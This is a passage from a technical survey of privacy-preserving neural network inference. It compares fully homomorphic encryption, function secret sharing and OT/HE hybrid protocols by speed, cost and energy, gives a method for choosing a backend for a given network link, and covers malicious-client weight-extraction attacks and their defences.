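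With four guesses, one of Vicuna-7B's 32 layers took 7.11 seconds on the link above, so a whole run would take nearly four minutes. If the private model accepts 65% of guesses, a run produces 1 + 0.65 + 0.65² + 0.65³ + 0.65⁴, or about 2.5 tokens on average, which works out to roughly a minute and a half per token. On a link with 400 megabits per second and a 40-millisecond delay in each direction, each token would take a little over four minutes. The 300-token answer would take more than seven hours even on the faster link. These runs use Nimbus's protocol for the weight layers, so the client would need the encrypted weights beforehand.

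The client can train the small model itself by sending the private model about a million tokens of public text without encryption and learning from its output probabilities, which would have cost about $10 at 2025 prices. This raises a privacy question for the server because it is a mild form of the model copying that query limits are meant to prevent. To avoid this, the server could train and publish a small model itself, which would probably also produce better guesses.

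## Inference entirely under encryption, and with precomputed keys

Every system described so far uses OT or garbled circuits for the comparisons in nonlinear layers, but the parties can avoid both. The server can compute the whole network on encrypted data, so that the client only sends its input and waits for the answer. Alternatively, someone can make large keys in advance that reduce each comparison to one short exchange.

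### Computing the whole network on ciphertexts

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows an unlimited number of additions and multiplications on a ciphertext. Hybrid protocols need only a few per ciphertext because they repeatedly convert back to secret shares. With FHE, the client encrypts its input, the server runs every layer, and the client decrypts the result. Communication adds one round trip plus the time to send the ciphertexts, however many layers the neural network has.

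Most FHE systems for neural networks use CKKS, the approximate scheme that BLB uses for its fused layers. Suppose the scale is 1,000 and the modulus is 10^15. The server multiplies 1.5, stored as 1,500, by 2.25, stored as 2,250, and gets 3,375,000, which has a scale of a million. It then divides the ciphertext and the modulus by 1,000, leaving 3,375, which represents 3.375, and a modulus of 10^12. Each further multiplication in sequence removes another factor of 1,000 from the modulus. The fourth multiplication overall would leave a modulus of 1,000, which is too small to hold 3,375.

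Bootstrapping restores the modulus without the decryption key. The server first treats the ciphertext as if it had the large modulus again, which adds an unknown multiple of the small modulus to the message. If the small modulus was 1,000,000, a message of 3,375 might become 2,003,375. The server then removes the extra 2,000,000 by evaluating, still under encryption, a polynomial that approximates a wave with a period of 1,000,000.

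Evaluating that polynomial also takes many multiplications. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs CKKS on several graphics processors, with a modulus made up of 28-bit primes. Each bootstrap uses up 33 of these primes and leaves 18 for the neural network. BERT-Base with 128 tokens needs 997 bootstraps, and Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, needs 5,890. Each bootstrap takes 19.5 milliseconds on one Nvidia H100, so bootstrapping accounts for about 19 of the 36 seconds that BERT-Base takes.

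The client must also create evaluation keys, which let the server rotate and multiply ciphertexts without decrypting them. Jayashankar and colleagues put their total size at 10 to 50 GB. Uploading them at 70 megabytes per second would take between 2 and 12 minutes, though the client does this only once.

The weights take even more memory because the server has to turn them into polynomials with very large coefficients. They would fill 1.5 TB for BERT-Base and 112 TB for Llama-3-8B. Cerium shrinks them to 16.6 GB and 982 GB by not storing repeated values in these polynomials. Llama-3-8B's weights still don't fit on a GPU, so Cerium loads each layer's weights from the host's memory just before using them.

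### Polynomials in place of ReLU and softmax

CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate, so the server has to replace every comparison, exponential and division with a polynomial. ReLU, for example, equals (x + |x|)/2. Between −1 and 1, the best quadratic approximation of |x| is x² + 1/8, so (x + x² + 1/8)/2 approximates ReLU with an error of at most 1/16. If the inputs range from −10 to 10, the best quadratic has ten times that error. Reducing the error to 1/16 again takes a polynomial of roughly ten times the degree, and each doubling of the degree adds one more sequential multiplication.

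Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…*, which describes a system for Llama 3, give a general bound with the same pattern, in which the polynomial degree sufficient for a given error grows in proportion to the width of the interval. This is a problem for large language models, where a few values are far larger than the rest and one polynomial has to cover them all. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, reduced these outliers without retraining by putting a few fixed tokens before the prompt, which absorb some of the extreme values, and by rotating the model's internal coordinates so that a large value spreads over many of them.

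An input outside the interval can still produce a badly wrong result, and the server can't detect this. Fan and colleagues chose their intervals from sample text and added a safety margin, but this can't guarantee that every user's text stays inside. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) surveyed CKKS systems for language models in *SoK* and report that only a fifth of the implementations both keep the whole prompt encrypted and run a standard model without changing or retraining it.

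### Comparisons with keys made in advance

Function secret sharing (FSS) splits a function, rather than a number, into two keys. Each party evaluates its own key on the same public input, and the two results add up to the function's value. The input to a ReLU is secret, so the parties have to mask it first.

For example, the client holds 200 and the server holds 81 as shares of the pixel value 25, modulo 256. A dealer, who never sees the pixel, has already picked a random mask of 100 and given the client 30 and the server 70 as shares of it. The parties add these to their pixel shares and exchange the results, 230 and 151, which sum to 125 modulo 256. Both learn 125, but because neither knows the mask, any pixel value could have produced it.

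The dealer has also written a table with 256 entries and split each entry into two random-looking shares. An entry is 1 if the masked number at that position stands for a non-negative value (here from 100 to 227) and 0 otherwise. At position 125, the client might find 77 and the server 180, which add up to 257, or 1 modulo 256. The parties get shares of the sign bit from a single exchange, whereas CrypTFlow2's comparison takes five rounds for 32-bit numbers.

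A table for 32-bit numbers would have 4.3 billion entries, so real schemes compress it into a tree of random seeds, much like the one in silent OT. By the formula in *KORD* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a 32-bit comparison key takes 5,344 bits (668 bytes) per party. FSS saves rounds and online traffic but increases total data, since silent OT needs less than 352 bits of communication for the whole comparison.

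The parties can use each key only once. If they masked two secret values with the same number, such as 100, the difference between the public results would equal the difference between the secrets. A busy service therefore needs a constant supply of new keys.

The dealer can prepare the linear layers too. To multiply shared values x and y, the parties use the same method as for the AND of two shared bits, with shares of random numbers a, b and ab from the dealer. They reveal x − a and y − b to each other and use the identity

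xy = ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b).

Each party can compute its share of the right-hand side alone. With matrices, the online traffic grows with the size of the two matrices rather than the number of multiplications, and neither party needs OT or HE.

### Who makes the keys

The dealer knows the mask, so a party that colluded with it could subtract 100 from 125 and read the pixel. The dealer is a third party, which Rathee and colleagues wanted to avoid, but it can go offline before the client has an image. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) assumes such a dealer and runs the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 23 seconds on GPUs, not counting the preparation.

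The client and server can make the keys together instead, but existing protocols build the tree one level at a time and exchange messages at every level. When Peng and colleagues reproduced the best of these protocols, one key for 16-bit inputs required about 80 KB of traffic per party. In their test with ResNet-18, making the keys took at least 96.9% of the total time.

Peng and colleagues propose placing a special chip at each party's site. The two chips share a secret from a one-time setup and make each pair of keys after one exchange of messages. This cut the share of time spent on keys to 11.9%. However, each party must trust the chip on the other's premises, and anyone who opens either chip can learn both parties' keys.

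### Three approaches on the same hardware

Huang, Maeng and Suh's April 2026 study, mentioned earlier for its operation counts, is the most direct comparison of these approaches. They ran every system on an Nvidia A6000 GPU. For FHE they used Cheddar for the ResNets and NEXUS for the BERT models, and for FSS they used Orca and Sigma. They also tested an optimised version of CrypTen, which multiplies with prepared random products and compares values by converting additive shares into shares of individual bits.

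Both parties ran on one machine, and the network time was calculated from the number of rounds and the message sizes, so the results leave out congestion and connections that don't use the link's full bandwidth. ResNet-50 and BERT-Base didn't fit in the GPU's memory under FHE, so those times are extrapolated from smaller layers.

The following times are in seconds for one input. The totals include the preparation, and the WAN has a round trip of 70 milliseconds.

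| Model | Link | CrypTen, total | FSS, total | FSS, online | FHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | LAN, 1 GB/s | 0.074 | 0.21 | 0.024 | 1.7 |
| | WAN, 70 MB/s | 14 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| | WAN, 1 GB/s | 14 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50 | LAN, 1 GB/s | 2.5 | 15 | 1.0 | 164 |
| | WAN, 70 MB/s | 59 | 168 | 18 | 164 |
| | WAN, 1 GB/s | 37 | 29 | 16 | 163 |
| BERT-Tiny | LAN, 1 GB/s | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 4.0 |
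| | WAN, 70 MB/s | 33 | 12 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| | WAN, 1 GB/s | 32 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| BERT-Base | LAN, 1 GB/s | 9.1 | 24 | 2.3 | 149 |
| | WAN, 70 MB/s | 243 | 301 | 47 | 149 |
| | WAN, 1 GB/s | 187 | 55 | 34 | 149 |

On the LAN, FHE took 16 to 66 times as long as CrypTen. On the WAN, it was the fastest for the two small models because the interactive protocols spent most of their time waiting on round trips. CrypTen's 14 seconds for ResNet-20 is the duration of 200 round trips. Huang, Maeng and Suh also tested both networks at 50 GB/s. On the WAN, this cut CrypTen's time for BERT-Base only from 187 to 183 seconds, while FSS's time fell from 55 to 38 seconds because its keys arrived faster.

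Batching changes the WAN results, since many inputs can share the same communication rounds. With batches of 128 on the 70 MB/s link, CrypTen processed 1.4 ResNet-20 images per second, against 0.6 for FHE and 0.4 for FSS. CrypTen also had the highest total throughput for the other three models on this link.

FSS reaches the speeds in its online column only while precomputed keys remain. Huang, Maeng and Suh simulated 200 jobs of 128 ResNet-20 images each, which together needed about 3.8 TB of keys, or roughly 150 MB per image. On the slow WAN, throughput fell from about 6 images per second to 0.4 once the keys ran out, and some jobs waited more than 300 seconds when the stock was too small.

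The study leaves out hybrids of HE and OT. It doesn't compare OT with HE for linear layers either, because the random products in CrypTen come from a dealer. Gupta and colleagues also point out that CrypTen truncates shares locally, which does not meet the standard definition of security. A client and server therefore could not achieve CrypTen's 2.5 seconds for ResNet-50 on their own. Cheetah, which needs no dealer, took 80 seconds on a slower LAN without a GPU.

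### Money and energy

Huang, Maeng and Suh estimated the cost of each inference from Amazon's cloud prices and found that the cost of the interactive protocols depends mainly on how much data they send, not on the link's speed or delay. Most of the cost of FSS is for delivering keys. Preparing the keys overnight spares the client the delay but doesn't reduce the cost. FHE's cost is fairly low and steady, and nearly all of it is for computation. CrypTen was sometimes cheaper than FHE.

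They publish only relative costs, but their rate for the fastest links, $0.02 per gigabyte, gives a rough idea of the transfer charge for one ResNet-50 image.

| System | Data sent | Transfer charge |
|---|---|---|
| CrypTFlow2, OT backend | 398 GB | $7.96 |
| CrypTFlow2, HE backend | 35 GB | $0.70 |
| FSS keys | About 10 GB | $0.20 |
| Cheetah | 2.5 GB | $0.05 |

These figures exclude the cost of the machines and the connection fee. On such a link the OT backend could be faster and still incur more than ten times the HE backend's transfer charges. A company that runs both machines in one data centre might pay nothing for traffic, but the two parties here usually don't share one.

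FHE used the most energy in most settings because it keeps the GPU busy throughout. Huang, Maeng and Suh assume that a busy GPU draws 250 watts, so 149 seconds of BERT-Base uses about 37 kilojoules. CrypTen used the least, although for the small models up to nearly half of its energy was used while machines waited for messages. FSS used more than FHE only on the slowest WAN. These estimates are based on typical power levels and running times, and they exclude the network's own energy use. Delivering about 17 GB of keys for one BERT-Base input would add about 14 kilojoules, at the 850 joules per gigabyte that Huang, Maeng and Suh quote.

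### Faster encrypted inference in 2026

The FHE times in the study are already out of date. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes a compiler that divides an encrypted computation among several GPUs. Its times are for 128 encrypted tokens on H100s, and for Llama-3-8B they cover only prompt processing.

| Model | System | One GPU | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
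| BERT-Base | Cerium | 36.1 s | 10.6 s |
| | TurboFHE | 15.0 s | 4.9 s |
| Llama-3-8B | Cerium | 370 s | 62 s |
| | Fan and colleagues | 366 s | Not tested |
| | TurboFHE | 94.5 s | 25.3 s |

The 15 seconds for BERT-Base is a tenth of the study's 149 seconds, though on a faster GPU, and less than either interactive system's total on any of the three WANs. On one A100, TurboFHE took 24.6 seconds. With the same type of GPU, the hybrid system BLB took 2.5 minutes on a 1-gigabit link and 13.2 minutes on a 100-megabit link with an 80-millisecond round trip. The FHE figures cover only the server's computation. A full-size ciphertext takes about 24 MB in Cerium's settings, so sending four, enough for the input in TurboFHE's method, would add about 8 seconds on the slower link.

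This reverses the usual order for transformers of this size, but the evidence doesn't extend to large image networks, since neither Cerium nor TurboFHE tests ResNet-50. The security goals can also differ, as Fan and colleagues treat the model's weights as public and protect only the client's prompt.

Eight H100s made BERT-Base only three times faster than one, because the GPUs exchange data during the computation and many steps have to wait for earlier ones. Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026), in *Terrazzo*, report 7.04 seconds per BERT-Base input on a single consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory. That is an average over 256 inputs processed together, which take about half an hour in total.

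Generating text token by token is still slow. On eight consumer GPUs, Park and colleagues' system running Llama-2-7B took 85 seconds to process a 4,096-token prompt, of which only the last 128 tokens were encrypted, and then 33 seconds per generated token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) reports 544 seconds per token for GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, with the whole generation loop under encryption. That was after reducing the number of bootstraps per token from 11,751 to 1,072.

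## Choosing a backend for a given network and link, and testing the choice

Published run times rarely come from the same neural network, machines and link that a team will use, but a simple model can use them to predict the team's own run times. Choosing between OT and HE for the linear layers takes six steps.

1. List the layers. For each linear layer, write down the bit width and the dimensions of its matrix product: M outputs, N inputs and K filter positions. Also count the ReLUs and the layers that the parties must process one after another.
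2. Estimate the volume and the rounds. The earlier formula, NKℓ × (128 + M(ℓ + 1)/2) bits, gives the OT traffic of a linear layer. HE traffic depends only on the input and output sizes, so a published figure for a layer of the same shape will do if the encryption settings match. A convolution with its ReLU and truncation takes roughly 25 rounds in CrypTFlow2's HE backend and 17 in its OT backend.
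3. Measure the link in each direction separately, then in both at once, with as many parallel connections as the protocol opens. Half the round-trip time is the one-way delay.
4. Time the computation on the machines that will run the service, with the number of threads they will really use.
5. Predict the running time of each backend.
6. Run a pilot and compare it with the prediction.

### The time model and the break-even bandwidth

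The prediction adds up three terms:

time = computation + volume ÷ bandwidth + rounds × one-way delay

If most of the data flows one way, the estimate should use the volume and bandwidth of the busier direction. A program that computes while it sends can finish in less than the sum of its computing and sending times.

The rounds differ little between the backends, so they can be left out of a first comparison. The two backends then take equally long at this speed:

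break-even bandwidth = (OT volume − HE volume) ÷ (HE computation − OT computation)

OT is faster than HE only above the break-even bandwidth. If HE needs no more computation than OT, HE is faster on every link.

In the LAN runs of Rathee and colleagues, for example, the link carried 377 megabytes per second, or 754 if both directions were full. SqueezeNet's OT run sent 26.07 GiB (28.0 GB), which takes 37 seconds at 754 megabytes per second. The run took 44.3 seconds, leaving about 7 for computation. The same subtraction leaves 52 seconds for HE. HE therefore sends 22.3 GB less but needs 44.5 seconds more computation, so the break-even bandwidth is 0.50 GB per second.

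| Network | OT computation | HE computation | Data saved by HE | Break-even, both directions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 7 s | 52 s | 22 GB | 0.50 GB/s |
| DenseNet121 | 62 s | 413 s | 195 GB | 0.56 GB/s |
| ResNet50 | 91 s | 500 s | 363 GB | 0.89 GB/s |

Per direction, these speeds are about 2.0, 2.2 and 3.6 gigabits per second. The test LAN ran at 3 gigabits per second, above the first two and below the third, which matches the backend measured as faster in each case. This agreement doesn't test the model, because the computation times come from the same runs.

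Better HE software raises the break-even bandwidth. The table below combines the 2020 OT figures with HE figures that Huang and colleagues measured in 2022, first for CrypTFlow2's HE backend on a newer library and then for Cheetah. The machines differed, so the values are rough, especially for Cheetah, where the OT and HE computation times are close.

| Network | HE backend, 2020 | HE backend, 2022 | Cheetah |
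|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 0.50 GB/s | 0.85 GB/s | About 3 GB/s |
| DenseNet121 | 0.56 GB/s | 1.1 GB/s | About 17 GB/s |
| ResNet50 | 0.89 GB/s | 2.2 GB/s | None |

Two machines on a 10-gigabit link can exchange 2.5 GB per second, counting both directions. For ResNet50, the model predicts about 250 seconds with OT and 510 with the 2020 HE backend, so OT is the better choice of the two. With Cheetah, it predicts under 80 seconds, so on this link the choice of HE software matters more than the choice between OT and the 2020 HE backend.

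### Where the model fails

The transatlantic runs test the model because it can predict their running times from the LAN computation times and the WAN's stated speed. The predictions below assume 40 megabytes per second in each direction, 40 milliseconds per round, and the round counts from step 2 for every convolution layer.

| Network | Backend | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | OT | 375 s | 293.6 s |
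| | HE | 148 s | 156.6 s |
| DenseNet121 | OT | 3,059 s | 2,257.7 s |
| | HE | 1,011 s | 1,124.7 s |
| ResNet50 | OT | 5,105 s | 3,611.6 s |
| | HE | 988 s | 936.0 s |

The HE predictions are within about 10% of the measurements, but the OT predictions are 28% to 41% too high. Dividing the OT volume by the measured time gives 95 to 110 megabytes per second for the three networks. That is well over the stated 40, and over the 80 that both directions could carry together.

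Sending in both directions at once, as the ReLU code does, accounts for only 80 megabytes per second. The linear layers could reach even that rate only if the code swapped sender and receiver for about half the multiplications, because otherwise the server sends nearly everything.

The parallel connections suggested earlier could explain the rest, though this is an inference. A TCP connection can send only a limited amount of data, called its window, before it must wait for an acknowledgement. With a round trip of 80 milliseconds, a window of 3.2 MB limits a connection to 40 MB per second, however fast the line is. If the bandwidth test used one connection and the protocol used several, the test would have measured the limit set by the window rather than the capacity of the line.

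The error did not change the choice here, because the WAN's bandwidth was far below the break-even point for every network. It would matter on a link within a factor of two of the break-even point, where only a pilot run can show which backend to choose.

### Pilot runs and emulated links

A pilot should run the actual network, or at least one layer of each shape, with both backends. Including OpenCheetah, a newer HE system, takes little extra work because it uses the same compiler.

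The netem module of Linux's traffic-control tool, `tc`, can simulate a slow link between two machines in the same room by delaying outgoing packets and limiting their rate. Running the following command on both machines produces an 80-millisecond round trip and 40 megabytes per second in each direction, if the network interface is named `eth0`.

`tc qdisc add dev eth0 root netem delay 40ms rate 320mbit limit 10000`

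The last setting lengthens netem's queue, which by default holds 1,000 packets, or about 1.5 MB. This link has slightly more data in transit, 1.6 MB, so the default queue could drop packets and slow the run. Running both parties on one machine also distorts the results, because they compete for the same processor cores and the rate limit on the internal interface covers both directions together.

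Three emulated runs are enough to check each term of the model. Suppose the first run has a limit of 100 megabytes per second in each direction and the second has a limit of 50. If the second takes 50 seconds longer, the effective volume is 5 GB, because 5 GB takes 50 seconds at the higher speed and 100 at the lower. If the program reports 10 GB of traffic, the parties must be sending in both directions at once. A third run with 10 milliseconds of extra delay each way shows how many rounds the parties wait for. If it takes 4 seconds longer, they wait for 400 rounds, at 10 milliseconds per round. An emulated link has no competing traffic, so the last pilot should use the real link at the hours when the service will run.

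MP-SPDZ offers a second way to compare the tools. According to the documentation in the code for *Actively Secure Polynomial Evaluation from Shared Polynomial Encodings*, MP-SPDZ can run CrypTFlow's SqueezeNet, ResNet and DenseNet models under many protocols. Two of these protocols, Semi and Hemi, are semi-honest and work modulo a prime, but Semi uses OT and Hemi uses HE. Both are general protocols that do not require either party to know the weights. Their absolute times are a poor guide to those of SCI or Cheetah, but the ratio between them on a given link is a useful check.

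### Mixing backends layer by layer

The break-even bandwidth varies between layers, so a network could use OT for some and HE for others. The estimates below combine the traffic formula at 37 bits with the single-thread HE times that Huang and colleagues measured. The estimates leave out OT's computation, so the true break-even points are higher. The bandwidths are for the server-to-client direction, since the server sends nearly all the OT data.

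| Layer of ResNet50 | OT data | Break-even against SCI-HE | Break-even against Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution, 7 × 7 filters | 11.5 GB | 0.45 GB/s | 10 GB/s |
| 1 × 1 convolution, 256 to 64 channels | 5.0 GB | 0.68 GB/s | 7.6 GB/s |
| Fully connected, 2,048 to 1,001 | 0.18 GB | 0.12 GB/s | 1.7 GB/s |

On the 2020 LAN, OT would probably have taken about half a second for the fully connected layer, compared with 1.5 seconds for SCI-HE. That saves only about one second of the more than nine minutes ResNet50 takes. Mixing the two backends is worthwhile only if OT is also faster for some of the convolutions, which take most of the time.

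Mixing backends also means converting between their number systems. Shares of x modulo a prime p add up to either x or x + p, so the parties use a secure comparison to subtract p where necessary without learning which case holds. With CrypTFlow2's comparison, they send up to about 5,300 bits per 37-bit value. This comes to a negligible 1.3 MB for the 2,048 inputs of the fully connected layer, but about 0.5 GB for the 802,816 outputs of the first convolution, more than six times what SCI-HE sends for the convolution itself. Silent OT would reduce the conversion after the convolution to about 40 MB.

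The parties could avoid the conversion by running OT modulo the prime, but the messages would then no longer get shorter from one bit to the next, and the traffic would nearly double. They could also avoid it by running slot-based HE on power-of-two shares, but this has the fourfold overhead mentioned earlier, because it needs a modulus of at least 2ℓ + 41 bits inside the encryption, or 115 bits for 37-bit values. Mixing is simplest with Cheetah, which needs no conversion, but even on the fully connected layer, OT would need a link of more than 13 gigabits per second to beat it.

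### Weak clients and work done in advance

Most measurements run the client on a server-class machine. Garimella and colleagues instead modelled the client as an Intel Atom board with four cores and 2 GB of memory, and the server as a 32-core AMD processor. They timed Delphi on ResNet-18 with 64-by-64-pixel images and a 1-gigabit wireless link split evenly between upload and download.

| Phase | Garbled circuits | HE | Sending data | Total |
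|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 25 s | 1,080 s | 704 s | 1,809 s |
| Online | 200 s | 0 s | 43 s | 243 s |

The offline phase takes 88% of the total. Its results also take up 41 GB of the client's storage per image, and the parties can use them only once. Garimella and colleagues simulated a client with 128 GB of storage and randomly timed requests. Preparation began to delay the answers at one request every two hours, and a queue formed at one every 70 minutes. At one every half hour, the client waited for both the queue and the whole protocol for each request.

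The weak client did almost all of the 200 seconds of online garbled-circuit work. When Garimella and colleagues swapped the roles so that the client garbled the circuits and the server evaluated them, this work took 11 seconds, although the online data transfer rose from 27 to 101 seconds. The client's storage fell from 41 to 8 GB, but it used 1.8 times as much energy on garbled circuits.

Running the HE work for all layers at the same time also cut its running time from 17.8 minutes to 2.4. This works only offline, when each layer starts from its own random numbers and does not wait for the previous layer's result. OT preparation for each layer is independent too, so a server could parallelise it the same way.

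These times do not apply to CrypTFlow2, which has no garbled circuits to store, but they show which inputs the model needs. The computation term must be measured on the client's own device, and the bandwidth must be the download speed if the server sends most of the data. A team can report the online time alone only if the gaps between requests are longer than the preparation time and the client can store the results of the preparation.

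The difference between OT and HE remains when the linear layers are moved offline. On a 40 MB/s link, one night would be enough to prepare only three or four ResNet50 inferences with the 2020 OT backend if the server sent all the data, compared with more than 30 using HE with 35 GB of traffic per inference.

### Errors that distort a comparison

Several mistakes can make either backend look better than it is, and most of them leave a visible sign.

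| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Setup left out | The first run is slower than later ones, or the network card counts more data than the program reports |
| Different thread counts | The gap between the backends changes when both use the same number of threads |
| Old HE library | The time falls after an update, but the traffic stays almost the same |
| Online time reported as total | HE layers appear to take almost no time |
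| Too few bits | Some predictions are wildly wrong, even without encryption |
| Confused units | Results are off by 7% (GB and GiB) or by a factor of 8 (bits and bytes) |

Online times alone can leave out almost all of the time HE takes. In Rathee and colleagues' comparison with Delphi, Delphi's linear layers took 10.7 seconds in total on MiniONN's CIFAR-10 network and 15.9 seconds on ResNet32, but less than 0.1 seconds online in both cases.

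Thread count matters more for HE than for OT, and the best number also depends on the workload. The *Artifact Appendix* for SIMC, a two-party system that uses HE and garbled circuits, recommends one thread for tests with one or two ReLUs and eight for more than 16, and warns that other machines may need other settings. A fair test runs both backends on the same machine, each with its own best thread count.

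Huang and colleagues describe their comparison with Delphi as a WAN test in the text but as a LAN test in the table caption, so anyone who reuses those times cannot be sure which type of link they apply to.

Wrong predictions can come from overflow or from local truncation, and a fixed-point run without encryption distinguishes the two. If that run also gives wrong predictions, the numbers have overflowed and need more bits or a smaller scale. If it is correct but the secure run occasionally fails, with results that change when the same image is run again, local truncation is the likely cause. With CrypTFlow2's exact protocols, any difference from the unencrypted run indicates a bug, whereas Cheetah's results normally vary in the last digits.

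### Clients that break the protocol

Both backends assume semi-honest parties, so neither protects the server from a client that deviates from the protocol. Such a client can change a shared value by changing its own share. In the earlier example, the client holds 200 and the server 81 as shares of 25. If the client uses 201 instead, the parties continue with 26, and the server cannot detect the change because every share looks random. The client can do this with OT by using the bits of 201 to choose messages, or with HE by encrypting 201.

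Suppose a client receives the raw scores from ResNet50's last layer. It runs the same image twice, the second time adding the fixed-point encoding of 1 to its share of one of the layer's 2,048 inputs. Each score changes by the weight that connects it to that input, apart from rounding. Repeating this for every input would reveal all two million weights of the layer in about 2,049 runs.

*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) presents a more general attack that extracts the weights of much deeper networks. It takes 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only the predictions, so limiting queries per client protects far less than it seems to. *SEEK* (2022) presents another extraction attack on hybrid protocols. *RobPI* (2026) describes a different attack, in which a malicious client manipulates the model's output with a small number of queries. Its defence, which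 includes training the network with added noise, lowers the attack's success rate by about 92%.

The stronger defence attaches a secret check value, called a message authentication code, to every shared number. The server picks a secret key, say 7, and the parties hold shares of both x = 25 and 7 × 25 = 175. A client that changes 25 to 26 would also have to add 7 to the 175, but it does not know the key. The server checks all these values together before it releases its share of the final result, so a client that cheats gets no answer.

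Muse's overhead compared with semi-honest protocols depends on which phase is measured. Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that its online phase is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than an equivalent semi-honest protocol and sends 1.4 times as much data, but they moved most of the extra work into preprocessing. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) report in *SIMC 2.0* that Muse's computation and communication are at least 15 times Delphi's.

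Later systems have reduced this overhead. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more efficient garbled-circuit protocol for ReLU, which made inference up to 11.4 times faster than Muse with 23 to 29 times less communication. *SIMC 2.0* reports a further speedup of 2.3 to 4.3 times, mostly from fewer HE rotations.

The newest of these systems, *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026), replaces the garbled circuits with function secret sharing. It also places the check values in the imaginary part of the complex numbers that CKKS encrypts, so one HE operation processes both the data and the check. The tests used a laptop processor and a 7-layer CIFAR-10 network.

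| System | Offline time | Online time | Total data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMC | 32.8 s | 34.5 s | 6,307 MB |
| CRISP | 16.4 s | 22.4 s | 214 MB |

CRISP's figure of 78 MB for offline data probably omits a large part of the work. Its online traffic implies about 170,000 ReLUs, so the offline data is less than 500 bytes for each. That is enough to deliver keys, but not for a client and server to generate them without a trusted dealer. Generating keys that way took about 80 KB per party for each key in tests by Peng and colleagues. CRISP also understates the communication for 262,144 ReLUs as 2 KB, while its own formula of 64 bits per ReLU gives about 2 MB.

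Fang and colleagues also warn of a flaw in SIMC that arises only when a developer optimises it by reusing garbled circuits for several inputs. The client may then learn the numbers that enter and leave each ReLU layer, and could use them to recover the weights by ordinary linear regression. Fang and colleagues demonstrated the weight recovery on one fully connected layer.

Protection against malicious clients still adds a lot of overhead. Cheetah, which is secure only against semi-honest adversaries, ran a comparable CIFAR-10 network in 3.55 seconds, although on different hardware. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) aims to reduce this overhead by adding a third, semi-honest party that must not collude with the others, so its protocol is no longer two-party.

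Muse, SIMC, SIMC 2.0 and CRISP all use HE for the linear layers, so a service that needs one of these defences has to use HE. MP-SPDZ includes both OT-based (MASCOT) and HE-based (LowGear) protocols that detect cheating by either party, and a team can use them to repeat the comparison under this stronger guarantee. A hospital group that serves a few partners under contract may reasonably accept the semi-honest assumption. A company that lets anyone on the internet query a valuable model should not run Cheetah or either CrypTFlow2 backend without such a defence.
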